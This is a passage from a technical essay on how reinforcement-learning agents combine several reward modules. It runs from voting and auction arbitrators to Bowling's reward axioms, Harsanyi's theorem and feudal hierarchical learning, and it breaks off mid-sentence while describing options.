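One of their methods gives each theory the same voting budget for an episode. At every step, the theories cast votes for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each theory learns to use its budget to its own advantage, which creates two problems. A theory with little at stake in an episode has no reason to save its votes, so it can have as much influence as one with much at stake. And a theory that only slightly prefers one action may put its whole budget on it, which prevents a compromise like the hallway from winning.

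The other method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting. The arbitrator rescales each theory's Q-values so that every theory's values vary by the same amount, on average, over the situations the agent meets, and then adds them up. If the choice in the table were the cleaning robot's only decision and its two modules had equal credence, the rescaled totals would be −0.30 for the kitchen, 0.66 for the hallway and −0.36 for the dock. The robot would sweep the hallway, even if the charging rewards were multiplied by ten.

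Variance voting violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the robot could also sweep the stairs, which the cleaning module values at 5 and the charging module at −20, because the robot would get stuck there. The stairs have the lowest total of the four options, so the robot doesn't sweep them, but adding them makes it sweep the kitchen instead of the hallway. The stairs make the charging module's values vary so much that rescaling shrinks its preference for the hallway to almost nothing.

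This kind of voting also reduces to using a single reward. Once the variances stop changing, rescaling a module's values multiplies them by a constant. Ecoffet and Lehman use Russell and Zimdars's result to point out that learning the separate values with Sarsa is then equivalent to learning from one weighted sum of the rewards. The voting method determines the weights, which a designer would otherwise have to choose.

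Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more practical reason to distrust the size of rewards. He imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes and that each resident can reward by turning a dial. A resident who turns the dial twice as far shouldn't get twice the control. In his method, each source of reward has a limited amount of influence to spread over the situations the agent might face, and the agent's policy is an average of the sources' votes.

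In one of Shelton's tests, the agent moves around two loops that meet at a junction. One source rewards it for passing a one-way door on the left loop, and the other rewards it for passing one on the right. If the agent learns from the sum of the two rewards, it circles one loop and has no incentive to try the other, so it never earns one source's reward. Shelton's method concentrates most of each source's influence at the junction, where the two sources favor different loops, and the agent picks a loop at random each time. If one source is removed, the agent switches to the loop the other one rewards, without relearning.

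Shelton doubts that any single reward signal could produce both the shared route and the automatic switch. The switch is an advantage of storing each source's preferences separately. But circling either loop already maximises the summed reward, so the shared route, which alternates randomly between them, can't earn more. Someone who prefers the shared route is judging the agent by another standard, presumably fairness.

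### An arbitrator with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell keep scale invariance and give up non-dictatorship. Their arbitrator, Arbi-Q, is itself a reinforcement learner, a kind of "benevolent dictator" over the modules. It can only choose which module gets control. That module takes its highest-valued action, and Arbi-Q receives a reward that represents the whole agent's goal. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten doesn't change which action it values most, so Arbi-Q's task stays the same.

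Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a simulated bunny that has to find food and avoid a wolf in a 5 × 5 grid. The full problem has 15,625 states. The FindFood module needs only the positions of the bunny and the food, and the AvoidWolf module needs only those of the bunny and the wolf, so each module has 625 states. Simpkins and Isbell call the arbitrator's reward LiveLongProsper, and they also used it as the score to judge every method.

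| What happens in a step | FindFood | AvoidWolf | LiveLongProsper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bunny eats | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The bunny meets the wolf | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With these rewards, adding Sarsa values led to scores similar to Arbi-Q's. The experimenters then multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, as if another programmer had written the module. The adding method settled at a clearly lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before.

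The table shows why adding worked at first. The two local rewards summed to 1.1 when the bunny ate, −1.1 when it met the wolf and 0 otherwise. These sums were the LiveLongProsper rewards multiplied by 2.2, with 1.1 then subtracted, so an agent that maximised the sum also maximised the score. After the change, meeting the wolf lowered the sum ten times as much as eating raised it, relative to an uneventful step. Their effects on the score were still equal and opposite. The adding method was still as good at maximising its sum, but the sum no longer matched what the experimenters wanted.

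Arbi-Q avoided this because it learned directly from the score. The experiment is good evidence that a global reward can coordinate modules with mismatched reward scales, but it isn't evidence that such modules can work without one. Somebody also has to write the global reward, and Simpkins and Isbell admit that it isn't obvious how. They suggest asking why the bunny should eat and why it should avoid the wolf, and their answer is so that it lives longer. In their framework, the global reward doesn't have to be related to the rewards inside the modules.

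Arbi-Q's arbitrator also has to learn about all 15,625 states, unless the designer finds a simpler description of the world for it. The modules were supposed to remove that burden. But the arbitrator chooses between two modules instead of four directions, so its table still has only 31,250 entries, half as many as an ordinary single learner's.

Gupta and colleagues noticed that Simpkins and Isbell had plotted the two methods on different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q was slower than adding by orders of magnitude. In their own tests with neural networks, the modules' reward scales again didn't affect Arbi-Q, but it learned slowly and settled on worse policies. They attribute these poor results to giving one module complete control, since a good move often has to take account of both the food and the wolf. In their tests, the wolf follows the bunny nearly all the time, so the bunny may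 die if FindFood is in charge and ignores the wolf. If AvoidWolf is in charge, the bunny ignores the food.

In GRACIAS, the method Gupta and colleagues propose, an arbitrator learns from a global reward how much weight to give each module in each situation. The weights range from 0 to 1, and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values. GRACIAS worked well on the bunny task, a racetrack and the arcade game Qbert, even when the modules' rewards were badly mismatched. Gupta and colleagues trained the modules with Q-learning despite the illusion of control, and the arbitrator could still learn useful weights.

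They also compared the methods on rewards with comparable scales, for which plain adding should be good enough. To find such rewards, they tried many scalings and looked for ones where adding did about as well as an ordinary single learner. This test relied on the global reward, because the local rewards alone don't show whether their scales are comparable. With matched scales, adding learned slightly faster than GRACIAS at first, since it had no weights to learn. But in Qbert, adding never found a good policy, probably because the importance of each subtask changes with the situation.

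### Inconsistent exchange rates

The original cleaning robot, which switches modules at 20 per cent charge, has no common scale. A designer could extend this approach by giving every situation its own local reward with its own balance of priorities. As long as only one reward applies at a time, a global scale would seem to add nothing.

The balances can still contradict each other. Suppose the kitchen reward makes the robot drive slower than normal, which takes 3 extra minutes and saves 1 unit of energy. The hallway reward makes it drive faster than normal, which saves 1 minute and uses 1 extra unit of energy. Each choice is right by that room's reward. But over both rooms, the robot takes 2 minutes longer than it would at normal speed and uses the same amount of energy, so it wastes an hour a day if it does this 30 times.

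A single exchange rate would prevent the loss. Suppose a unit of energy is worth p minutes everywhere. Driving slowly in the kitchen is worthwhile only if p is more than 3, and driving fast in the hallway only if p is less than 1, so no value of p justifies both. If p is between 1 and 3, the robot drives at normal speed in both rooms. The owner doesn't have to know exactly what energy is worth, and even an owner with incomplete preferences, who can't compare minutes with energy at all, would prefer to save the 2 minutes.

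The argument holds only if a minute or a unit of energy is worth the same in both rooms. If someone is waiting to use the hallway, a minute there may be worth more than a minute in the kitchen, and the robot is right to use more energy to save it. The robot must also be able to use energy saved in one room in the other. If it had a dock between the rooms, it might start each one with a full battery, and energy saved in the kitchen would be no use in the hallway. Different exchange rates are a mistake only where the robot could have moved the resource between the rooms. Similarly, the weights in GRACIAS change between situations without being inconsistent, because the arbitrator learns all of them from one global reward.

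### Prices in place of a global reward

Someone who doubts the need for a global reward can accept all this and reply that a shared exchange rate between energy and time is not a reward. The designer sets both modules to count a unit of energy as 2 minutes. The kitchen module compares 3 minutes with 2 and drives normally, and the hallway module compares 2 minutes with 1 and does the same. Neither module has information about what the other is doing. The robot doesn't add up its performance over the day, and no part of it learns from such a total.

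Nobody has to work out the right price in advance, either. The robot could start with a guess, raise the price whenever the battery goes flat before evening, and lower it whenever some charge is left over. Modules that can save energy with little loss of reward will then cut their use first, much as firms with cheap alternatives to electricity do when the tariff rises.

The reply is correct about the training signal, but the robot's decisions still use a single scale, because the price puts minutes and energy in common units. An observer could describe the robot as minimising one number, the minutes it takes plus twice the energy it uses. Prices also coordinate only the effects that have a price. If sweeping the kitchen blows dust into the hallway and neither module is charged for it, the robot may keep sweeping the same dust back and forth.

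In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026), policies bid for control of the agent. The main example is a robot that delivers food to cats in a shelter, with a separate policy for each cat. At regular intervals, every policy submits an action and a bid, and the highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction. A penalty proportional to the bid reduces the bidder's reward. One version applies this penalty only to the winner, and the other applies it to every policy.

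The penalty is meant to make each policy's bid reflect how much it gains by winning. Suppose that winning the next auction is worth 5 to one cat's policy, because the cat is about to wander off, and 2 to another's, and that the penalty is 0.5 per unit bid. The second policy gains nothing by winning with a bid of 4 and loses by winning with a higher one. The first can win with a bid of 5 and have a net gain of 2.5. Shabadi and Mallik prove that in any stable outcome where the penalty applies only to the winner and the policies don't randomise their bids, the policy with the most to gain wins, provided its lead is large enough and the bidding limit is high enough. If the penalty applies to every policy and there are at least three policies, the stable outcome involves random bids. With gains of 5 and 2 and a smaller gain for every other policy, the policy with the most to gain wins 80 per cent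 of the time.

The experiments compared the auctions with a single policy that learned from the total reward and with deep W-learning, a neural-network version of the winner-take-all rule. The cat score is the number of cats fed minus the number that left unfed. The other two tasks are arcade games in which each enemy ship has its own policy.

| Method | Cat feeder | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
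| Auction, everybody pays | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Auction, winner pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Single policy (best version) | 51.8 | 359 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

The single policy scored −51.6 on the cat task when its reward was the plain total, and 51.8 only after the experimenters gave more weight to the more urgent cats. This better formula for the single reward removed most of the auction's lead, and all of it in the version where only the winner is penalized for its bid. In Assault, nearly all bids were zero, which made control almost random, and Shabadi and Mallik suspect that the improvement there came from splitting up the objectives. The cat task is better evidence that the penalty itself helps, because without it all the policies overbid and performance suffered.

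The auction's clearest advantage is that goals can be added or removed as the robot runs. When a new cat asks for food, the robot starts another copy of the same policy. Shabadi and Mallik trained the system with eight cats and ran it with up to fourteen, and it still served them all. A single policy with a fixed list of rewards would need retraining or a special design to do this.

No policy in the auction receives the total reward, but the bids still share one scale. The cats' rewards were all of the same kind, so the policies started out comparable. If one cat's rewards were multiplied by ten, winning would be worth ten times as much to its policy while the price of a bid stayed the same, so that policy would outbid the others. When Shabadi and Mallik added a policy for charging the battery, they boosted its bids by an amount that depended on the battery level, which set by hand how much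 charging counted relative to feeding. They also judge the whole robot by the sum of all the rewards, and admit that the auction doesn't always maximise it. The policy for one very urgent cat in a far corner can outbid the policies for a crowd of slightly less urgent cats in the opposite corner, even if feeding the crowd would earn more reward.

### Scheduling

In some tasks, goals can be compared by deadline instead of by reward. A common scheduling rule gives control to the goal with the least slack, which is the time left before the deadline minus the time the job needs. A cat that is 9 steps away and will leave in 10 steps has a slack of 1, while a cat that is 5 steps away and will leave in 30 has a slack of 25. The robot goes to the first cat, although the second is nearer, and can still reach both. Slack is measured in time for every goal, so inflating a reward can't distort the schedule.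 Shabadi and Mallik prove that when targets don't move and nothing happens by chance, a stable outcome of their auction, like this rule, always selects a critically urgent goal if there is one.

Scheduling works best when the agent can achieve all its goals and only has to decide their order. In *Auction-based scheduling*, Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2024) give each policy a fixed budget at the start, which it uses to bid for the right to choose the next action. Each policy comes from solving a bidding game for its own goal, so a designer can write or replace it without changing the others. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games* (2026) extended the method from two goals to more. The goals are conditions that a path either meets or doesn't, such as visiting a certain place, and the agent has to meet all of them. The 2026 paper also describes another recent scheduler that picks a policy at random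 at each turn and still meets every goal with probability 1.

These agents don't need to know how much one goal is worth relative to another, because they never have to sacrifice one. A robot does need to know this if two cats in opposite corners will both leave in ten steps and it can feed only one. Both cats have the same slack, so the schedule doesn't determine which one goes hungry.

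## When can many goals be written as one reward?

If a robot can feed only one of two cats, someone has to rank the possible outcomes for the robot as a whole. Bowling and colleagues proved that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking of histories and gambles if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

### The five axioms

For any two gambles, completeness requires the owner to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Being indifferent is different from being unable to compare them. If the owner is indifferent between a clean kitchen and a clean hallway, they should prefer a clean kitchen plus one unit of charge to the clean hallway. An owner who can't compare the two rooms may still be unable to compare them after the charge is added.

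Transitivity means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. This rules out cycles like the one majority voting produced among the kitchen, the hallway and the dock.

Independence means that if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, that outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

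Continuity requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C ranks equal to B. An owner breaks this axiom by refusing to accept any risk of a fire, even one in a trillion, in return for a clean flat.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking meets these four axioms exactly when it has a utility function. This function, u, gives each history a number, and one gamble ranks above another when its expected utility is higher.

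The four axioms are already enough for a scalar reward. Let h·t be a history h followed by one more step t. The reward for that step can be the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. For example, an owner might want the robot to sweep both the kitchen and the hallway, but gain nothing if it sweeps a room twice. Sweeping the kitchen then earns 1 the first time and 0 after that. However, the reward may depend on everything the robot has done since it started, and the robot and an observer may both lack the memory to calculate it.

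The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence on the past. Suppose the same first step t comes before two possible continuations, A and B. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, once t comes first, the preference between A and B is γ(t) times as strong as it was without t. The same γ(t) has to work for every A and B. In terms of utility, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

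Now let A be any history h and let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0. If r(t) stands for the utility of the step t on its own, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted return, written one step at a time.

### What "if and only if" adds

If a ranking meets all five axioms, the theorem guarantees that it has a reward and a discount. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs both from comparisons between gambles on very short histories. Because the ranking determines the discount, the designer can't set it separately. For instance, if sweeping once has a utility of 4 and sweeping twice has a utility of 7.6, the discount is 7.6/4 − 1 = 0.9.

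Conversely, every reward of this kind produces a ranking that meets all five axioms. So if a goal breaks any of the axioms, no reward that depends only on the latest step can match it. Anyone who believes that a goal is a counterexample to the reward hypothesis should therefore be able to name the axiom it breaks or reject one of the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem doesn't show how to derive a ranking for the whole robot from its modules' rewards. An owner who doesn't know how to trade off dirt against charge doesn't yet have a ranking that the theorem could apply to.

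### Goals that need memory

Abel and colleagues describe an agent with two states and the same two actions, 1 and 2, in each. The designer wants the agent to use a different action in each state, and either arrangement is acceptable. No Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, makes those two policies optimal and no others. If it is optimal to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, each is a best action in its state. If the reverse is also optimal, both actions are best in both states, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too.

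*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the general rule. A Markov reward can make exactly the policies in a given set optimal only if a designer can define that set by listing the acceptable actions for each state and allowing every combination. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test. So does "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability", because any reward that made this policy optimal would also make it optimal to play rock every time.

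Abel's two-action task breaks the fifth axiom, under which a first step can weaken the preference between two continuations but not reverse it. In this task, action 2 is the better continuation after action 1 but the worse one after action 2. If the second state also records the agent's first action, the designer can express the task by giving a reward of 1 for choosing the other action next.

Tasks like this are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no Markov reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a reward when the acceptable policies could differ in value, as long as each beat every unacceptable one. For example, if only "2 then 2" is unacceptable, the designer can give action 2 a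 lower reward than action 1 in both states.

Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a Markov reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. An agent with a separate local reward for each environment can therefore be given a task that no single reward over those states can express. But if the state includes a label for the current environment, a designer can combine the local rewards into one function that looks up the right one. This function counts as a single reward, although it adds nothing to the local rewards it contains.

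Caution about risk can also require memory. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this preference with a utility function that flattens out as the total grows. Suppose the robot's owner values a day's work at the square root of the dirt collected:

| Dirt already in the bin | Utility after a sure 5 | Expected utility after the gamble |
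|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 10.27 |

The robot should avoid risk when its bin is empty and gamble when it is full. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express a curved function of the return, such as this square root, if the discount is at least 0.5 and the reward must rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions correctly. But the owner's ranking meets the first four axioms. If the robot can measure how much is in its bin, its reward for each step could be the increase in the square root of that amount.

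Other goals concern what an agent could do, not only what it does. An owner might want the robot always to be able to get back to its dock. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. For any particular flat, a designer can list the places with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. That list would be wrong in a different flat, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment. They find it unsatisfactory to write a new reward for each flat, because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to handle environments the designer doesn't know in detail.

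A modal reward is still defined as one number per step, and that number depends on where actions lead as well as on the current state and action. Computing it may therefore require a model of the world, but that is not a reason to have several rewards.

### Goals that fit no scalar reward

Memory doesn't help with a goal that breaks one of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that adding a constraint can make a goal break one of them. The payoffs in their example also suit the cleaning robot. Suppose sweeping collects 1 unit of dirt and uses 1 unit of charge, while docking collects nothing and adds 1 unit of charge. The owner wants the robot to collect as much dirt as possible without an expected net loss of charge.

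| Plan | Expected dirt | Expected change in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A: toss a coin to decide between sweeping and docking | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: sweep | 1 | −1 |
| Even chance of A or docking | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of B or docking | 0.5 | 0 |

A ranks above B because B breaks the condition. Independence requires A to stay ahead when each plan is changed to include a 50% chance of docking instead. But both mixed plans meet the condition, and the one with B collects more dirt, so the order reverses.

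Giving charge a fixed weight in the reward doesn't reproduce this goal either. If a unit of charge counts for less than 0.5 units of dirt, the robot always sweeps and breaks the condition. If it counts for more, the robot always docks and collects nothing. At exactly 0.5, sweeping, docking and every mixture of them earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the even mixture that the owner wants. A weight that rises as the battery runs down and falls as it recovers could make the robot alternate, but that weight depends on what the robot has done before.

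Fairness can conflict with independence in the same way. Suppose the robot can feed only one of two cats, and the owner judges a plan by the expected reward of the cat that does worse. Feeding a particular cat scores 0, because the other one gets nothing. Tossing a coin gives each cat an expected reward of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. A weighted sum of the cats' rewards can't rank the coin toss above both other plans, because the coin toss's sum is the average of the other two plans' sums, and an average of two numbers is never larger than both.

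An owner could instead score each day by how the worse-off cat did and average over days. This owner assigns a utility to every history, so a scalar reward exists, though it may need memory. But one cat goes hungry whichever way the coin lands, so this owner has no reason to prefer the coin toss. An owner breaks the axiom only if they care about the cats' chances of being fed, and not just about which cats end up fed.

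Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several only if the rule for combining them amounts to a weighted sum. They examine four rules that no Markov reward can reproduce, except in degenerate cases. One maximises the worst result among the rewards. Another puts the rewards in strict order of priority, so that the second matters only when two policies tie on the first. A third maximises the number of rewards that reach a threshold, and the last maximises one reward once another has reached its threshold.

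Their standard is demanding because the single reward has to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They argue that learners in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish a fairly good policy from a worse one. A single reward can cover more cases if the designer only needs it to have the right optimum in one known environment.

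Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several rewards with thresholds can also express tasks that a single Markov reward can't. For Abel's two-action task, one reward could count uses of action 1 and the other uses of action 2. If the agent visits each state once and has to score at least 1 on both counts, "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" pass and the other two policies fail. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressive power always comes from breaking at least one axiom.

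### Modules with different discounts

Even a plain sum can make the agent reverse its plan if the modules discount the future at different rates. Suppose one module has a discount factor of 0.9 and can get a reward of 1 at step 3. Another has a discount factor of 0.5 and can get a reward of 2 at the same step, but the agent can take only one of the two. At step 0, the first reward is worth 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 and the second is worth 0.5³ × 2 = 0.25, so the agent plans to take the first. At step 3, the rewards are no longer discounted and are worth 1 and 2, so the agent takes the second, although it has learned nothing new.

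The agent can keep to its plan by continuing to use the old weights. At step 3, it would still multiply the first reward by 0.729 and the second by 0.125, so it would take the first as planned.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how costly such reversals can be. An agent chooses each day between play, which earns 0.5 and has a discount of 0.5, and work, which earns 0.3 and has a discount of 0.9. It adds up the two discounted totals:

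| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, so it puts off work again and ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. An arbitrator that adds up the Q-values of modules with different discount factors can fail in the same way.

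Pitis proves that no fixed weighting avoids the problem in general. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences and those defined by each objective are rational, that today's preferences about tomorrow match the preferences held tomorrow, and that the agent is indifferent between options that tie on every objective. If two policies tie on the play objective, only the work objective can decide between them, so the agent has to discount at work's rate. By the same argument with the roles swapped, it also has to discount at play's rate, which is possible only if the two rates are equal.

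The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount after every step, which requires one extra number per objective. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. The agent still maximises a single total, but the reward for play depends on how long it has been running.

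Carried weights also make the agent follow its first day's preferences on every later day. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of the weight on work, so the agent never plays again, even if its preferences have changed. Pitis objects to this and suggests blending the carried weights with fresh ones at each step. In one example, the agent's preferences gradually shift towards taking an occasional day off. With 95 per cent weight on the past, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is only about 1 per cent worse than the original plan.

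### Does an agent have to satisfy the axioms?

Some of the goals that break an axiom, such as giving two cats an equal chance, don't look foolish. The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will do badly by its own standards. This is easiest to see for transitivity, using an example philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a robot in the kitchen prefers the dock to the kitchen, the hallway to the dock and the kitchen to the hallway, and will spend a unit of charge on each improvement. After three moves it is back in the kitchen with three fewer units of charge.

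The money pump for completeness needs only two trades. Suppose the robot can't compare a clean kitchen with a clean hallway, even if one comes with an extra unit of charge. It starts with a clean kitchen and 10 units of charge. Someone offers to swap the clean kitchen for a clean hallway, and since the robot doesn't prefer what it has, it may accept. It is then offered a clean kitchen with 9 units of charge. It can't compare this with what it has either, so it may accept again. It now has a clean kitchen, as it did at the start, but one less unit of charge.

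However, incomplete preferences permit these trades but don't require them. The robot can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It would then turn down the second offer, because it once had the same kitchen with more charge. This rule requires the robot to remember what it gave up, but not to decide how the kitchen compares with the hallway.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) criticises the claim, common in AI safety writing for about fifteen years, that certain theorems prove an agent will pursue dominated strategies (ones worse than another available strategy) unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley reconstructs the argument as combining this claim with the premise that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, to conclude that such agents will be expected-utility maximisers.

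Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, establishes that an agent has a utility function exactly when it meets the four axioms, but not that an agent without one loses anything. Thornley is right, and the same is true of Bowling's theorem. A money pump can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences only if the agent also follows a careless rule for acting on them.

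In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that a market of utility-maximising traders is inexploitable but does not itself maximise a utility function, because its preferences are incomplete and depend on the path it has taken. He also argued that one can view any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a market or committee of this kind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which revisits the essay, explains that the idea came from asking what utility function the world's financial markets have.

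The cleaning robot becomes such a committee if each module can veto any change of plan. The cleaning module prefers sweeping the hallway to driving to the dock, and the charging module prefers the dock. Whichever plan the robot has first, the module that prefers it vetoes a switch to the other. The robot therefore keeps its first plan, and no single scale ranks one plan above the other.

Vetoes can also block changes that would benefit every module if made together. Suppose one change of plan would raise the cleaning module's reward by 3 and lower the charging module's by 1, and a later change would do the reverse. The charging module vetoes the first change and the cleaning module vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave each module 2 better off. The modules would do better by agreeing in advance to accept both, much as a shared exchange rate prevented waste in the kitchen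 and hallway. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make binding agreements of this kind, and that these agreements make their preferences complete.

This conclusion depends on the committee judging one trade at a time. It could instead compare whole plans and choose any plan for which no alternative is better for one module and at least as good for the other. It would then accept the two changes together, since both modules gain from the pair. Several plans will often pass this test, and the committee can pick one and stick to it without ranking them all.

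A scalar can still be useful to an agent with incomplete preferences. Bowling and colleagues mention that Robert Aumann in 1962 developed a version of utility theory that doesn't require complete preferences. In Aumann's theory, an option that ranks above another always has the higher utility, but utilities can also differ between options that the agent's preferences don't rank.

For example, an owner might prefer one outcome to another only if it is better on dirt or charge and no worse on the other. A suitable utility function is then the dirt collected plus p times the charge. For any positive p, a robot that maximises this function never picks an outcome that the owner ranks below another available one. But different values of p, such as 1 and 7, can lead to very different behaviour, and the owner's preferences don't favour either, so the designer has to choose.

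Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life. Standard decision theory treats people who have them as irrational and gives them no advice. The paper argues for revising the theory to cover such people.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if the whole agent should have a utility function, it isn't obvious that this function should be a sum of its modules' utilities. The best argument for a sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He was concerned with how a society should combine its members' preferences, but the members can equally be modules. As Pitis explains, the theorem has four premises:

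- Each module's preferences meet the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
- The whole agent's preferences meet them too.
- If every module is indifferent between two gambles, so is the whole agent. Pitis calls this Pareto indifference.
- The modules and the whole agent assign the same probabilities to events.

The whole agent's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the modules' utilities, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation.

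To see why, suppose a pair of numbers gives the two modules' utilities for each outcome. By Pareto indifference, the whole agent's utility can depend only on this pair. Suppose it is 0 for (0, 0), 8 for (4, 0) and 4 for (0, 4). An even chance of the last two outcomes gives each module an expected utility of 2. The whole agent also uses expected utility, so it values this gamble at (8 + 4)/2 = 6. Both modules are indifferent between the gamble and any outcome with the pair (2, 2), so the whole agent must value that outcome at 6 too, which is 2 × 2 + 1 × 2. Similar gambles fix its utility for every other pair, always with weights of 2 and 1.

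The argument is powerful because none of its premises involves addition, so anyone who rejects the weighted sum has to reject a premise. For example, an owner who wants to toss a coin between the cats denies that the whole agent's preferences should satisfy independence. The committee with vetoes has no complete ranking, so it violates completeness. Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums extends Harsanyi's result to reinforcement learning, where histories can go on forever and only gambles that some policy can produce matter.

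Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. If a designer multiplies the charging module's rewards by ten, the theorem still holds with that module's weight one tenth as large, so an arbitrator can't use the theorem to compare modules with different scales. The weights can also be negative, because Pitis deliberately chose a weak premise that lets the whole agent go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. Every weight is positive under a stronger premise, which requires the whole agent to prefer A to B whenever at least one module does and no module prefers B.

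The premise about shared probabilities is easy to overlook, and modules that learn separately can violate it. The Q-learning modules in the room with two exits violated it because each calculated its values as if the agent would leave by a different exit.

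## What does the global reward do in hierarchical reinforcement learning?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning puts one part of an agent above another, whereas Harsanyi's theorem treats the agent's modules as equals. In a robot, for example, an upper level picks a subgoal, such as reaching the dock, and a lower level finds the movements that get there. In the simplest version, the upper level learns from the global reward which subgoals to set, and the lower level learns from a local reward for reaching them. The global reward therefore affects the robot's movements only through the choice of subgoals.

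Designers use hierarchies mainly because long tasks are hard to learn one step at a time. In Q-learning, each update carries information about a reward back by a single step. If the route to the dock takes 40 steps, the robot may need many trips before its estimates at the start of the route are accurate. An upper level that treats the same route as three choices, one for each room, only has to carry that information back through three choices.

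### Reward hiding

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their agent on a medieval fiefdom. The maze is divided into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, down to small squares. Each area has a manager. Only the lowest level moves the agent. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy can order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area.

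The managers follow a principle called reward hiding. A sub-manager gets a reward for carrying out its order, even if the order was a mistake. If it fails, it gets nothing, even if the failure brings the agent to the goal. This is Minsky's local scheme, in which Charles gets a reward for selling radios that the firm can't deliver. Reward hiding lets the lower levels get good at moving around before the agent has found the goal.

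Managers update their Q-values only when every level below them has obeyed, because the result of a disobeyed order could mislead them. If a manager orders a move north and the agent ends up further south, the result doesn't show the value of going north.

Dayan and Hinton compared this agent with ordinary Q-learning in a 32 × 32 maze. The feudal agent was slower at first, because it wasted many moves that didn't carry out any order, but later it learned to reach the goal much more quickly. When they moved the goal, the feudal agent again started slowly, since its upper levels had to learn not to search in the old place, and then overtook Q-learning. Its lower levels could still use what they had learned about getting around. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the advantage means little.

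The scheme can also be wasteful, because each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every order it might receive, even orders that don't help with the task. The division into squares sometimes led the agent the wrong way around a barrier.

In this maze, the global reward depends on how quickly the agent finds the goal, and it directly trains only the top of the hierarchy. Without it, the lower managers could still learn to go north on command, but the agent would have no basis for preferring one command to another.

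The top manager's reward measures how well the whole agent has done, and the other managers are rewarded for carrying out orders that depend on it. It is therefore more than the local reward of one more module, even though only the top manager receives it. The same was true of the global reward from which Arbi-Q's arbitrator learned which module to put in charge.

### Choosing among ready-made skills

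The lower level doesn't have to learn from any reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, which are courses of action that an agent can choose as if they were single actions. An option has three parts: a policy, a condition for stopping and a set of situations in which the agent may start it. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer writes a robot's docking policy by hand. The robot can start the option whenever its charger is in sight, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

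The agent learns a Q-value for each option from the global reward. If an option runs for k steps and the rewards along the way have a discounted sum of r, the target for its Q-value is

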